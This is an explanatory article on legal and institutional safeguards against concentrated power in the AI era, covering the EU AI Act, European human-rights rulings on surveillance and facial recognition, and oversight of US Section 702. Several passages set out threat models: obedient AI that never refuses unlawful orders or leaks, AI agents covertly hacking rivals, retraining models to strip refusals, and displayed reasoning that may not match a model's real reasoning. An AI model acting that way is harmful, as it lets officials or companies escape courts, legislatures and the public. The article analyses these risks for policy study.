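# Legal and institutional safeguards for distributed power in the AI era

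## What these safeguards are and how AI strains them

The laws and institutions that keep power distributed stop any one person, office or company from acting without answering to somebody else. Some are centuries old, such as the division of government into branches, or the rule that police need a judge's permission to search a house. Others are more recent. The United States passed a general statute in 1978 providing for inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal departments, and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Most of these safeguards date from a time when governing took very large numbers of people. Legal scholars now ask how well they will work once governments and companies use artificial intelligence for work that used to need thousands of staff.

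Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. Power is distributed when no actor can do this in every area. A minister, for example, needs the legislature's money, a police chief needs a judge, and a company needs customers who could go elsewhere. By that standard, power today is very unequal but still spread out. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections and over two billion in electoral democracies, and puts every company's share of world income below 1%.

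AI could weaken these safeguards in two ways. A government could escape its checks if a president or ministry used AI to watch, police or punish people in ways that courts and legislatures could not see or could not stop in time. A company could also gain power that no one can check if governments, armies and other businesses came to rely on systems that it alone controls. The supply of computing power already gives some grounds for the second worry. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia took 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) adds that most countries cannot train a leading model themselves, so a government that buys one also takes on the developer's choices about what the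 model will and won't do.

80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

### How hard each legal instrument is to undo

How hard a safeguard is to remove depends largely on its legal form. The table runs from the hardest to remove to the easiest.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | AI example |
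|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Usually a supermajority, often with an election or regional votes as well | Greece's proposed clause on AI |
| Treaty (an agreement between states) | A state that withdraws, under its own constitutional rules | The Council of Europe's AI convention |
| Statute (a law that a legislature passes) | The legislature, usually by simple majority | The EU AI Act, which is formally an EU "regulation" but comes from a legislature |
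| Regulation (a detailed rule that an agency writes under a statute) | The agency, normally after public notice and comment | The US Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on exports of AI chips |
| Executive order (a president's written instruction to agencies) | The president or any successor, by signature | President Biden's October 2023 order on AI |
| Agency policy | The head of the agency | The Pentagon's procedures for autonomous weapons |
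| Contract | Either side, as the terms allow | The US Defense Department's AI contracts of July 2025 |

Greece illustrates the difference between the top row and the middle ones. In May 2026 Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis proposed a constitutional clause under which AI "shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", according to The Star's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* (2026). Proto Thema's *Step by step constitutional revision in Greece* (2026) explains that to amend the constitution, parliament votes twice, at least a month apart, on which articles to open. Voters then elect a new parliament, which settles the wording. An article needs only 151 of the 300 votes in the new parliament if it won at least 180 in the old one; otherwise it needs 180. The governing party's proposals fell short of 180 in July, Ta Nea's *Συνταγματική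 Αναθεώρηση* (2026) reported, so their final wording depends on other parties. Earlier that month the same parliament had passed an ordinary bill to apply the EU AI Act, as iefimerida reported in *Βουλή* (2026), on the committee stage, and *Υπερψηφίστηκε το σχέδιο Νόμου για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), on the final vote.

A rule can rank high in the table and still be weak. A commentary in the Greek paper To Vima warned that "AI in the constitution" could turn out to be a placeholder rather than a legal commitment. The Council of Europe's convention has a similar weakness for now. The Council, a human-rights body of 46 states that is separate from the EU, calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, and the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June. But the convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including three from Council members,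 according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. By October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed one ratification, from the EU, which is not a member. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified.

The European Parliament wants to add protections near the top of the table. It has voted 405 to 133 for a non-binding resolution that proposes, among other things, adding a right to "algorithmic transparency" to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

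Safeguards in the lower rows can be removed quickly. President Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. The chip-export rule, which the Commerce Department had issued a week earlier, should have been harder to undo, but in May the department announced that it would not enforce it, two days before companies had to comply. An agency can usually stop enforcing a rule much faster than it can repeal it. The order of the rows is approximate. For example, US presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, so it can be easier for the United States to leave a treaty than to repeal a statute.

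AI companies also write rules for their own products, but these rules are not law. Anthropic, a frontier AI company (a developer of the most capable general-purpose models), uses the name "constitution" for the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. An essay in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, objects to the name because a political constitution allocates power and limits rulers to protect the ruled. Anthropic can also rewrite the document. A commentary from the University of Oxford notes that the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the current one does not mention human rights by name.

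### Basic constitutional terms

Separation of powers divides government among a legislature, an executive and courts that can each block the others. In the United States, Congress passes laws and approves spending, the president carries the laws out, and judges settle disputes about both. In parliamentary systems the government normally has a majority in the legislature, so courts, opposition parties and second chambers do more of the checking.

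Judicial review is the power of courts to strike down or halt government acts that break the law or the constitution. Courts cannot start cases themselves, so someone with a grievance has to know enough to sue, and then do it. Judges may also hold back. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes a long American pattern of courts deferring to presidents who cite national security or an emergency. It lists *Youngstown*, the 1952 case that stopped President Truman's seizure of steel mills, among the famous exceptions.

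A warrant is a judge's permission for a particular search or seizure, and officers must show their grounds before they get it. Requiring permission in advance is valuable because most other checks operate after the harm. The weak point is what counts as a search. Rozenshtein notes that US federal employees have so little legal expectation of privacy at work that the government may run AI over most of their emails and messages.

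An oversight body is an institution outside an agency's chain of command that can inspect and report on the agency's work, and sometimes stop it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies on behalf of Congress, is one example. Most such bodies can publish findings but cannot compel anyone to act on them.

Preemption is the rule by which national law displaces state or regional law on the same matter. EU law prevails over conflicting national law in much the same way. Preemption can extend a protection to a whole country, but it can also replace a strict local rule with a lax national one.

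### Why the checks depend on people

Rozenshtein, a former junior lawyer in the Justice Department, argues that practical limits have constrained presidents more than constitutional ones. He cites Truman's prediction, when Dwight Eisenhower won the presidency in 1952, that the general would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. The federal government has nearly three million employees, who can delay, misread instructions or quietly resist, and who often do not know what the president wants.

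Anthropic observes in Claude's constitution that people who tried to seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply, and that the attempt fails when enough of them refuse. Stead and Hobbs write that company bosses have depended on boards and senior executives in a comparable way. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that governments listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes, labour and military service. Their evidence comes from states that rely on oil revenue rather than broad taxation, where accountability tends to be weaker. Oil states differ from other countries in many respects, so the comparison is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

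The fullest account of how AI affects this arrangement is *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026), a research agenda by legal scholars, two of them from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). It starts from the hypothesis that, unless policy intervenes, better AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts. Data centres and trained models are easier to control from one place than the skills of millions of workers. Congress, with its many members and two parties, is slower to use AI.

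The most obvious loss is officials' ability to refuse unlawful orders. US law protects officials from punishment at work if they refuse to break the law, a later administration might prosecute those who obey, and officials have consciences and political views of their own. An AI system built for obedience has none of these reasons to refuse. Leaks would dry up as well. The public learned of the My Lai massacre, the contents of the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because individuals spoke up. A government will engineer its AI systems to keep secrets, and officials may give them the most controversial work for that reason. Delay is also a safeguard, because a court can stop an unlawful act only while it is under way. If agencies can act everywhere at once and finish within hours, the people they harm will have to sue for compensation afterwards, which is hard to win from the federal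 government. O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that an AI agent could hack a rival politician without revealing that it works for the state.

Rozenshtein's lecture adds that AI could strain ordinary law enforcement. Legislators set harsh penalties assuming that overstretched prosecutors would ignore most minor breaches, so a system that detects every breach would make the same statutes far more severe without a vote. He also describes how a president, who can attend to perhaps 20 or 30 issues, could use a model trained on his speeches and orders to check every permit and memo against his preferences. He sees an early step in that direction in 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. Meta could not refuse, because anyone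 can download and run Llama.

AI decisions are also harder to investigate afterward. Investigators can cross-examine an official under oath, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably confirm that the reasoning a model displays is the reasoning that produced its decision.

Little of this had happened by May 2026, when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that AI had yet to transform how the executive branch works. There are striking individual cases, such as the Pentagon's video-analysis programme Project Maven, where Rozenshtein says 20 people now do what once took 2,000. But the argument is still mostly a forecast based on a plausible mechanism. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that power might also stay distributed for other reasons, for instance if competition keeps many developers close to the frontier. Developers also choose how obedient their AI systems are. Anthropic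 wants Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab needs, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. Some lawyers would go further and require law-following AI, meaning systems built to refuse unlawful actions no matter who orders them.

Human friction is a crude check. A clerk who stalls an illegal order uses the same methods as one who stalls a lawful order he dislikes, and voters who elected a government to change something have good reason to resent the second clerk. O'Keefe and colleagues concede this. They do not present the existing bureaucracy as a model of efficiency, they see significant benefits in a president who can carry out his programme, and some of them want AI to have an expansive role in administration. Rozenshtein expects AI to bring faster service and less bias. The three scholars ask which kinds of friction protect liberty and which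 are waste, and they leave the answer to further research.

If the informal checks weaken, the formal ones must do more to limit power, and in the United States they are in poor condition. LawAI's edition of *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* lists twelve recent strains on them, including mass firings of inspectors general, pressure on AI companies to remove safeguards against government misuse, and greater difficulty getting preliminary injunctions, the court orders that halt a policy while a case proceeds.

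### Three questions for any safeguard

It helps to ask who can trigger a safeguard, who enforces it and who can switch it off. A warrant requirement is strong on the whole, because police must apply before they search, a judge can refuse, and only a legislature or a higher court can narrow the rule. An inspector general can usually open an inquiry without a complaint but cannot punish what the inquiry finds, and a president can fire the inspector. Biden's executive order on AI depended on the White House to trigger it, enforce it and keep it in place.

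AI complicates the last question. If the safeguard is a model that its developer has trained to refuse certain requests, anyone who holds the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can retrain it to comply. The holder may be the office or company that needs restraining.

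## Human-rights limits on state surveillance

AI can take over surveillance work from large staffs. Software can now search intercepted messages, or match faces in a crowd against a database, at very little cost per person. Human-rights treaties limit governments' use of such tools, and in Europe people who think their government has exceeded those limits can take it to an international court.

The two main treaties are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that binds most countries, including the United States, and the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the members of the Council of Europe. Article 17 of the Covenant forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. Article 8 of the Convention protects much the same things, but its enforcement is far stronger because the European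 Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg issues judgments that bind the losing state. The UN's Human Rights Committee can only give its views on a person's complaint, and only if the state has accepted the complaints procedure, which the United States has not done.

### The test that courts apply

Article 8 allows interference with privacy only "in accordance with the law" and where "necessary in a democratic society" for certain aims. The European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Mass surveillance* (2024) lists these aims, which include national security, public safety and the prevention of crime. Article 17 has no such list, but the Human Rights Committee reads "arbitrary" to mean that an interference must be reasonable, necessary and proportionate to its purpose, so the two tests are close in practice.

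A court first checks whether the surveillance has a clear legal basis. People must be able to find the law and understand from it when officials may use the power. Russia failed this requirement in 2011 over a database that logged an activist's train and air journeys, because the ministry had never published the order governing the database, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *New technologies* (2024). The government must then name a legitimate aim, which it can nearly always do.

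Necessity and proportionality are harder to show. The measure must meet what the Court calls a "pressing social need", and the damage to privacy must not outweigh the benefit. The Council of Europe's *Privacy and data protection; Freedom of Expression and Freedom of Assembly* gives a stricter standard for secret surveillance, which is permissible only as far as it is strictly necessary to protect democratic institutions. Governments still have wide discretion in choosing how to protect national security.

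States must provide safeguards against abuse and a remedy for people whose rights they violate. When police intercept communications in a criminal investigation, the law must specify which offences justify interception, whose communications can be intercepted, how long interception can last, how officials handle the data, what precautions they take when sharing it, and when they must erase it. The European Court of Human Rights prefers supervision by a judge. It will accept another independent body with real powers, but not a judge who approves requests without checking the facts.

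### The European Court's main rulings

The leading case on mass interception arose after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed British and American surveillance programmes in 2013. Some of the American collection took place under Section 702, a US law that allows the government to collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant. According to the American Society of International Law, civil liberties groups and journalists complained to the European Court of Human Rights that British agencies had probably intercepted their messages.

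In *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but only with "end-to-end safeguards" that get stricter as the process moves from collecting messages to reading them. It found Britain's system inadequate because warrants were approved by a minister rather than someone independent of the government, warrant applications did not list the categories of search terms, and analysts could search for a particular person without prior internal approval. The Court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), reports that the ruling against the system was unanimous, but that the judges accepted the rules for requesting intercepted material from foreign agencies by 12 votes to 5. The Court also added two requirements to its earlier six. Neerhut and Hutson, in *European Court of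 Human Rights holds that mass surveillance is not fundamentally*, describe the new ones as independent supervision and independent review afterwards.

Critics thought the Court had conceded the main point. In a dissent quoted by EFF, an American digital-rights group, Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque wrote that the Court had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". On the blog Strasbourg Observers, Martin Scheinin and Sophie Duroy (2026) describe the Court's approach to surveillance as "proceduralist", meaning that it checks the procedures around a power more than the need for it. AI strengthens this criticism because the Court assumed that the worst intrusion comes late, when an analyst reads selected messages, whereas a language model could read and summarise every intercepted message at the start.

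In *Pietrzak v. Poland*, four people from civil liberties groups and a lawyer complained to the European Court of Human Rights about Polish surveillance law as a whole. The Court sometimes accepts a complaint about the mere existence of a law because people under secret surveillance seldom find out (European Court of Human Rights, *Surveillance measures*). The applicants said that Polish law gave people who suspected surveillance no way to complain about it (European Court of Human Rights, *Right to respect for private life of applicants who complained about Polish*, 2024). The Court found violations of Article 8 in three areas: the rules for secret surveillance by police and intelligence services, the storage of everyone's communications data for possible later use, and the powers under an anti-terrorism law. Review by Polish judges did not make up for the missing safeguards, according to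 ECBA (2024), an association of criminal lawyers that intervened in the case.

*Podchasov v. Russia*, also from 2024, concerned a Russian law that required messaging services to store their users' communications and give the authorities whatever they needed to decrypt them. The FSB, Russia's security service, ordered Telegram to help it read certain users' encrypted chats. Telegram refused because it could not comply without weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, took the case to Strasbourg and won. In the passage reproduced in flyingpenguin's *European Court of Human Rights*, the Court held that it was not necessary in a democratic society to store all users' messages, give security services direct access without adequate safeguards, or require the decryption of end-to-end encrypted chats. The European Audiovisual Observatory considers the judgment highly relevant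 to every state in the Convention system.

The European Court of Human Rights ruling that deals most directly with AI is *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the protest on a public Telegram channel and identified Glukhin within two days. They arrested him in the underground a week after the protest, and he said the officers told him that facial recognition cameras had found him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

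Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The Court inferred its use from how quickly they identified him, the lack of any other explanation and the government's failure to deny it. It unanimously found violations of his rights to privacy and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 plus his legal costs. But it expressly declined to decide whether facial recognition is justified in general. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, Cocito (2024) takes the judgment to mean that police may use the technology if detailed rules and adequate safeguards govern it.

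A ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union could restrict the databases that facial recognition depends on. In 2020 Paris police detained a man at a climate protest, and he refused to be fingerprinted and photographed. A court acquitted him of the original offence but fined him €300 for the refusal. In March 2026 the EU court held that suspicion alone does not justify taking biometric data, according to its *A police authority may, in a criminal investigation, collect biometric data* (2026). Police must find the collection strictly necessary in the individual case and give reasons, however brief. The French database that stores such photographs holds 9 million and is the basis for police facial recognition, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net writes in EDRi's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France’s police profiling* (2026). The Paris appeal court still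 has to apply the ruling.

### An example: live facial recognition at a demonstration

If police put cameras around a square where a peaceful march will end and use software to compare each passing face with a watchlist, they interfere with the marchers' privacy. This is true even though the marchers are in public, because the software extracts biometric data that can identify them.

The police need a law that specifies who may go on the watchlist, where cameras may go and what happens to the data. The Russian rules in Glukhin's case allowed biometric processing "in connection with the administration of justice", which put almost no limit on it, and the Court strongly doubted that the rules were clear enough. Voice of Vienna's *Austrian Police Face Backlash Over Illegal Facial Recognition* reports that Austria's data protection authority also ruled against police who photographed a climate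 protester and ran the picture through a biometric database. The authority found that the police had no proper legal basis for this, and the interior ministry said it would appeal.

British courts have been more lenient. Parliament has passed no specific law on police facial recognition, so forces rely on their own policies (Ball, 2026, *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*). In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Ed Bridges, a campaigner whom South Wales Police had probably scanned at a protest against the arms trade, because the force's policy left officers too much choice about whom to look for and where. But it accepted that a better policy could be enough. In April 2026 the High Court found that London's Metropolitan Police had such a policy, with "adequate safeguards against abuse" (Eastern Eye, *London police win court battle over live facial recognition*).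 The claimants were Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped after a false match, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Thompson said he would appeal.

The aim is the easy part. Preventing crime is legitimate, and the Court was willing to assume that aim even for Russia.

Necessity depends mostly on the watchlist. Live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification, and attendance at a protest reveals political opinions, which get extra protection. A list of people who once failed to register a demonstration would not meet the necessity test. A short list of people who are wanted for violent attacks and whom police have good reason to expect at the march might meet it, if officers with photographs could not find them. The UN human rights office was stricter in a 2020 report that the Court quoted in Glukhin's case. It wanted exceptions only where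 there are concrete signs of serious crime, and noted doubts about whether facial recognition at a peaceful protest could ever meet the test.

Facial recognition raises human-rights concerns even when it is accurate, because protesters who fear a government's attention have more reason to worry about a correct match than a false one. The Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, said that more than three million faces passed the force's cameras in 2025, with only 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest.

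A good system would require approval from outside the police unit, immediate deletion of faces that do not match, and a log of every use. Without the log, people could not prove that a scan took place and so could not challenge it. On this reading of the case law, a narrow search for dangerous people could be lawful, but identifying the marchers in general could not.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act replaces some of this case-by-case judgement with a ban. Since February 2025, police in the EU may not use "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places except where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

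- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to locate or identify a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, a country must first pass a law that allows the exception. Police must assess the effect on rights, register the system and get approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without approval, but must apply for it within 24 hours, and if they are refused they must stop and delete the data. The list of crimes includes murder and terrorism, but also sabotage, which a hostile government might try to stretch to cover disruptive protesters. The Act also bans building face databases by untargeted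 scraping of the internet or CCTV, and using biometric data to infer people's political opinions.

Police who search recorded footage face weaker rules. The Act classes the systems they use as "high-risk", so police may use them under conditions, including outside approval within 48 hours in most cases. Those conditions do not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU moved the start date for this class of systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay covers a wide range of police tools, since biometrics and law enforcement are both high-risk fields, according to Biometric Update's *EU publishes digital omnibus leaving AI Act future uncertain*. The same amendments kept the ban on live identification. They also added two prohibitions, in force since 2 December 2026, but these concern sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, according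 to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's convention is more general. States that join must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, manage its risks and give people a way to complain. The convention bans no particular technology and creates no court. The states that have joined meet to discuss how each is applying it.

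The convention needs four more ratifications to take effect. BABL AI notes that it would then enter into force at the start of the month after a three-month wait, so even if the missing states ratified this December, it would not take effect before April 2027. The European Parliament approved the EU's participation by 455 votes to 101, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a declaration included in the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the EU promises to apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so ratification will probably change little for companies inside the EU.

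### The exclusions for national security

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. An intelligence agency can therefore use live facial recognition for national security despite the ban. If it lends the system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies. The convention excludes national defence and does not require states to apply its rules to national security activities, although those activities must still respect human-rights law and democratic institutions.

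Governments give several reasons for exempting national security and military systems from AI rules. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so many of them regard it as outside the EU's authority. They also consider the international law of armed conflict a better fit for military systems. Intelligence agencies fear that registers, audits and published assessments would show adversaries what the agencies can do and how to evade it. This last concern is reasonable, but it supports secret inspection by a trusted body more than it supports having no rules.

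The European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security. Protecting it can justify interfering with a right, but the interference must also be lawful and necessary in a democratic society. In February 2026 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously ruled against Bulgaria, whose law let its secret services place undercover agents in organisations and the liberal professions. Vassileva (2026) explains in *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* that the law contained no effective guarantees against arbitrary use. An intelligence agency that adopts AI is therefore still subject to the Court's review, but usually years later and only if somebody finds enough evidence to sue.

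### What happens after a judgment

The Court can declare a violation and award money, but it cannot repeal a law. When a state loses, a committee of the member governments presses it to fix the problem.

The United Kingdom has often complied, though slowly. In 2008 the Court ruled against the indefinite storage of unconvicted people's DNA and fingerprints, and in 2012 Parliament restricted the practice in England and Wales. Monckton Chambers' *ECHR Grand Chamber Issues Landmark Judgment on Surveillance and Data Protection* (2021) notes that *Big Brother Watch* concerned a law from 2000. Parliament had already replaced that law in 2016 with one that requires a judicial commissioner to approve a minister's warrants, so most of the reform came from domestic pressure before the final judgment.

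Litigation can also change practice before a court rules. After Thompson and Carlo began their case, the Metropolitan Police stopped putting victims and associates of wanted people on its watchlists, according to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over*. The government has since promised a legal framework for facial recognition and plans to increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50.

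Hungary has a worse record. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights criticised an anti-terrorism law that let the government alone order surveillance of virtually anyone, and Hungary left that arrangement in place for years. In February 2026 Hungary lost again in the Court's *Case of Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026), this time over a law that allowed indiscriminate secret "integrity testing" of state employees. EDRi's *European Court of Human Rights* (2024) reports that after the Polish ruling, the applicants could only urge their government to change the law without further delay.

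The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and six months later Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights can still rule on anything that happened before 16 September 2022, so it could decide Glukhin and Podchasov, but Russians cannot bring a case there over anything their government has done since. Russia stopped answering the Court's letters in March 2022, and that June it passed a law against carrying out judgments that took effect after its expulsion. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights still binds Russia, but no court enforces it. Moscow had about 175,000 cameras with live facial recognition in September 2020 and more than 220,000 by 2022.

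## Independent oversight of intelligence agencies

Court rulings on secret surveillance usually come years late, if at all, so democracies also let a few outsiders inspect their intelligence agencies. These outsiders matter more as AI replaces analysts who might have reported abuses.

### Four kinds of overseer

Some countries require a court to approve surveillance in advance. In the United States, this is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The chief justice selects its eleven federal judges, who meet in secret and usually hear only the government's side. The president cannot dismiss them, but they depend heavily on what the agencies tell them.

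Inspectors general work inside departments and agencies, where they can demand files and interview staff. They report to both the agency head and Congress but cannot compel either to act.

Expert boards review whole programmes. The main American board is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has five seats and checks whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. Its members can read classified files and publish recommendations, but agencies may ignore the recommendations.

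Legislative committees have the most formal power, because a legislature can rewrite the law or cut an agency's funding. But their members must keep the secrets they learn. In April 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned colleagues that the surveillance court had found "major compliance problems", though Senate rules barred him from publishing the ruling.

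### How Section 702 works

Section 702, the American law for collecting foreigners' communications without individual warrants, involves all four. It expired in June 2026, but the system it set up still runs under orders the court issued before then.

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies, ask the court to approve one or more certifications. A certification describes a category of intelligence, such as counterterrorism, and includes rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching their messages. The court approves the categories and rules for up to a year, but does not approve individual targets. It sometimes refuses approval. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the director's office (ODNI) records that in February 2025 the court rejected a new certification on drug trafficking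 because two agencies' rules did not spell out a strict enough standard for information about Americans. The government amended the rules, and the court approved them in April.

The National Security Agency (NSA) or the FBI then chooses phone numbers and email addresses that it believes foreigners abroad are using. Staff must write down the facts behind each choice. The government orders American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications. ODNI estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, 30% more than in 2023. The agencies may not target Americans or anyone in the United States, but if a target in Karachi exchanges emails with a cousin in Ohio, the agencies get the cousin's emails too.

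An FBI agent can search the collected messages for the cousin's name or email address without asking a judge. The search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, and the FBI must keep a record of it. A 2024 law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, bans most searches that look only for evidence of a crime and requires the FBI's deputy director to approve searches aimed at politicians or the media. The FBI counted 119,383 searches for Americans' information in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025.

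In the last stage of oversight, the Justice Department audits the NSA's targeting decisions and the FBI's searches. The government must tell the court and Congress about every breach it identifies, and the court can limit the programme or order agencies to delete data. But auditors can review only the searches that agencies record.

### The ruling on search filters

An FBI system had a filter that let agents open a surveillance target's communications, pick someone from a list of people in contact with the target, and read that person's messages. The FBI did not record this as a search. Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter around August 2024 and worried that each use should have counted as a separate search, according to an inspector general's report quoted in CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026).

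On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court ruled on filters of this kind. The ruling is still secret, so the public knows about it only through leaks and politicians' hints. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarises reports by WIRED and The New York Times. The court objected that analysts could reach Americans' messages without the approvals, written justifications and records that the law requires. It held that narrowing results to one American's messages counts as searching for that person. It ordered the government to rebuild the filters but allowed collection to continue for another year. The Justice Department appealed, and no outcome is public.

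This question will come up again with AI. An analyst could ask a language model to summarise everything a target discussed last month, and the summary might include what an American told the target even though nobody typed the American's name. Under the reported reasoning, asking the model for one American's messages would count as a search. It is less clear how the rules apply when a model reads everything and selects whom to mention without being given a name.

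The law gave the government 180 days to declassify the ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. That deadline passed on September 13. In October, Wyden and another Democratic senator, Adam Schiff, wrote to demand the ruling and the names of the officials responsible for the delay. The administration had used its compliance record to argue for renewal. A government fact sheet dated eight days after the ruling credited the FBI with 98.9% compliance in its searches for Americans. IBTimes UK reports that none of the seven fact sheets issued that month mentioned the court's findings.

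### How the law lapsed

In 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for only two years so that it would have to reconsider the programme. In April 2026 it passed a ten-day extension. On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that had no warrant requirement and was tied to an unrelated ban on a digital dollar. The Senate's Republican leader would not support that version, and the next day the House voted 261 to 111 for a 45-day extension instead. Wyden agreed to the extension after the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee promised to press for release of the secret ruling within 15 days (Nextgov, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026), but the administration did not release it.

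President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator and political ally, as acting director of national intelligence. House Democrats refused to extend the programme while Pulte held the job. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the three-year bill on June 5, and the House rejected a short extension by 218 to 198 on June 11. Section 702 lapsed the next day.

Collection continued because the original law keeps existing orders in force until they expire. The court's March approval lasts a year, until March 17, 2027 by most accounts. Companies still have to comply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the court can still hold a company in contempt for refusing, and companies that obey keep their protection from lawsuits. The yearly approval is meant to limit surveillance, but here it allows a programme to run for up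 to nine months after its legal basis expired.

If Congress does nothing and the orders run out, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In June, however, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order might replace a court-supervised programme with one outside the court's oversight.

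### The year-end fight over renewal

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January. Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before then. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has proposed adding the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wants a renewal this year and says a later one would produce "a very different 702".

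Twenty-seven organisations have asked congressional leaders to keep the Section 702 surveillance programme out of the defence bill, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). Their objection is partly procedural. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* notes that legislators who want a warrant rule would have to vote against the entire defence bill to make their point.

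The urgency of renewal depends on what happens in March. Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in July, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, but he was concerned that internet companies might start to refuse to cooperate. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank that favours reform, says that once the government applies for new certifications, the existing ones stay in force until the court decides. If Goitein is right, there is less reason to settle the matter in December.

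The defence bill was in trouble by early December because of disputes over spending and the war with Iran, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). On December 3 the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, began the process for a Senate vote on a larger bill that might combine it with government funding, as Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*. Negotiators had not released the text, so it was unclear whether it would include Section 702.

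### Should the FBI need a warrant?

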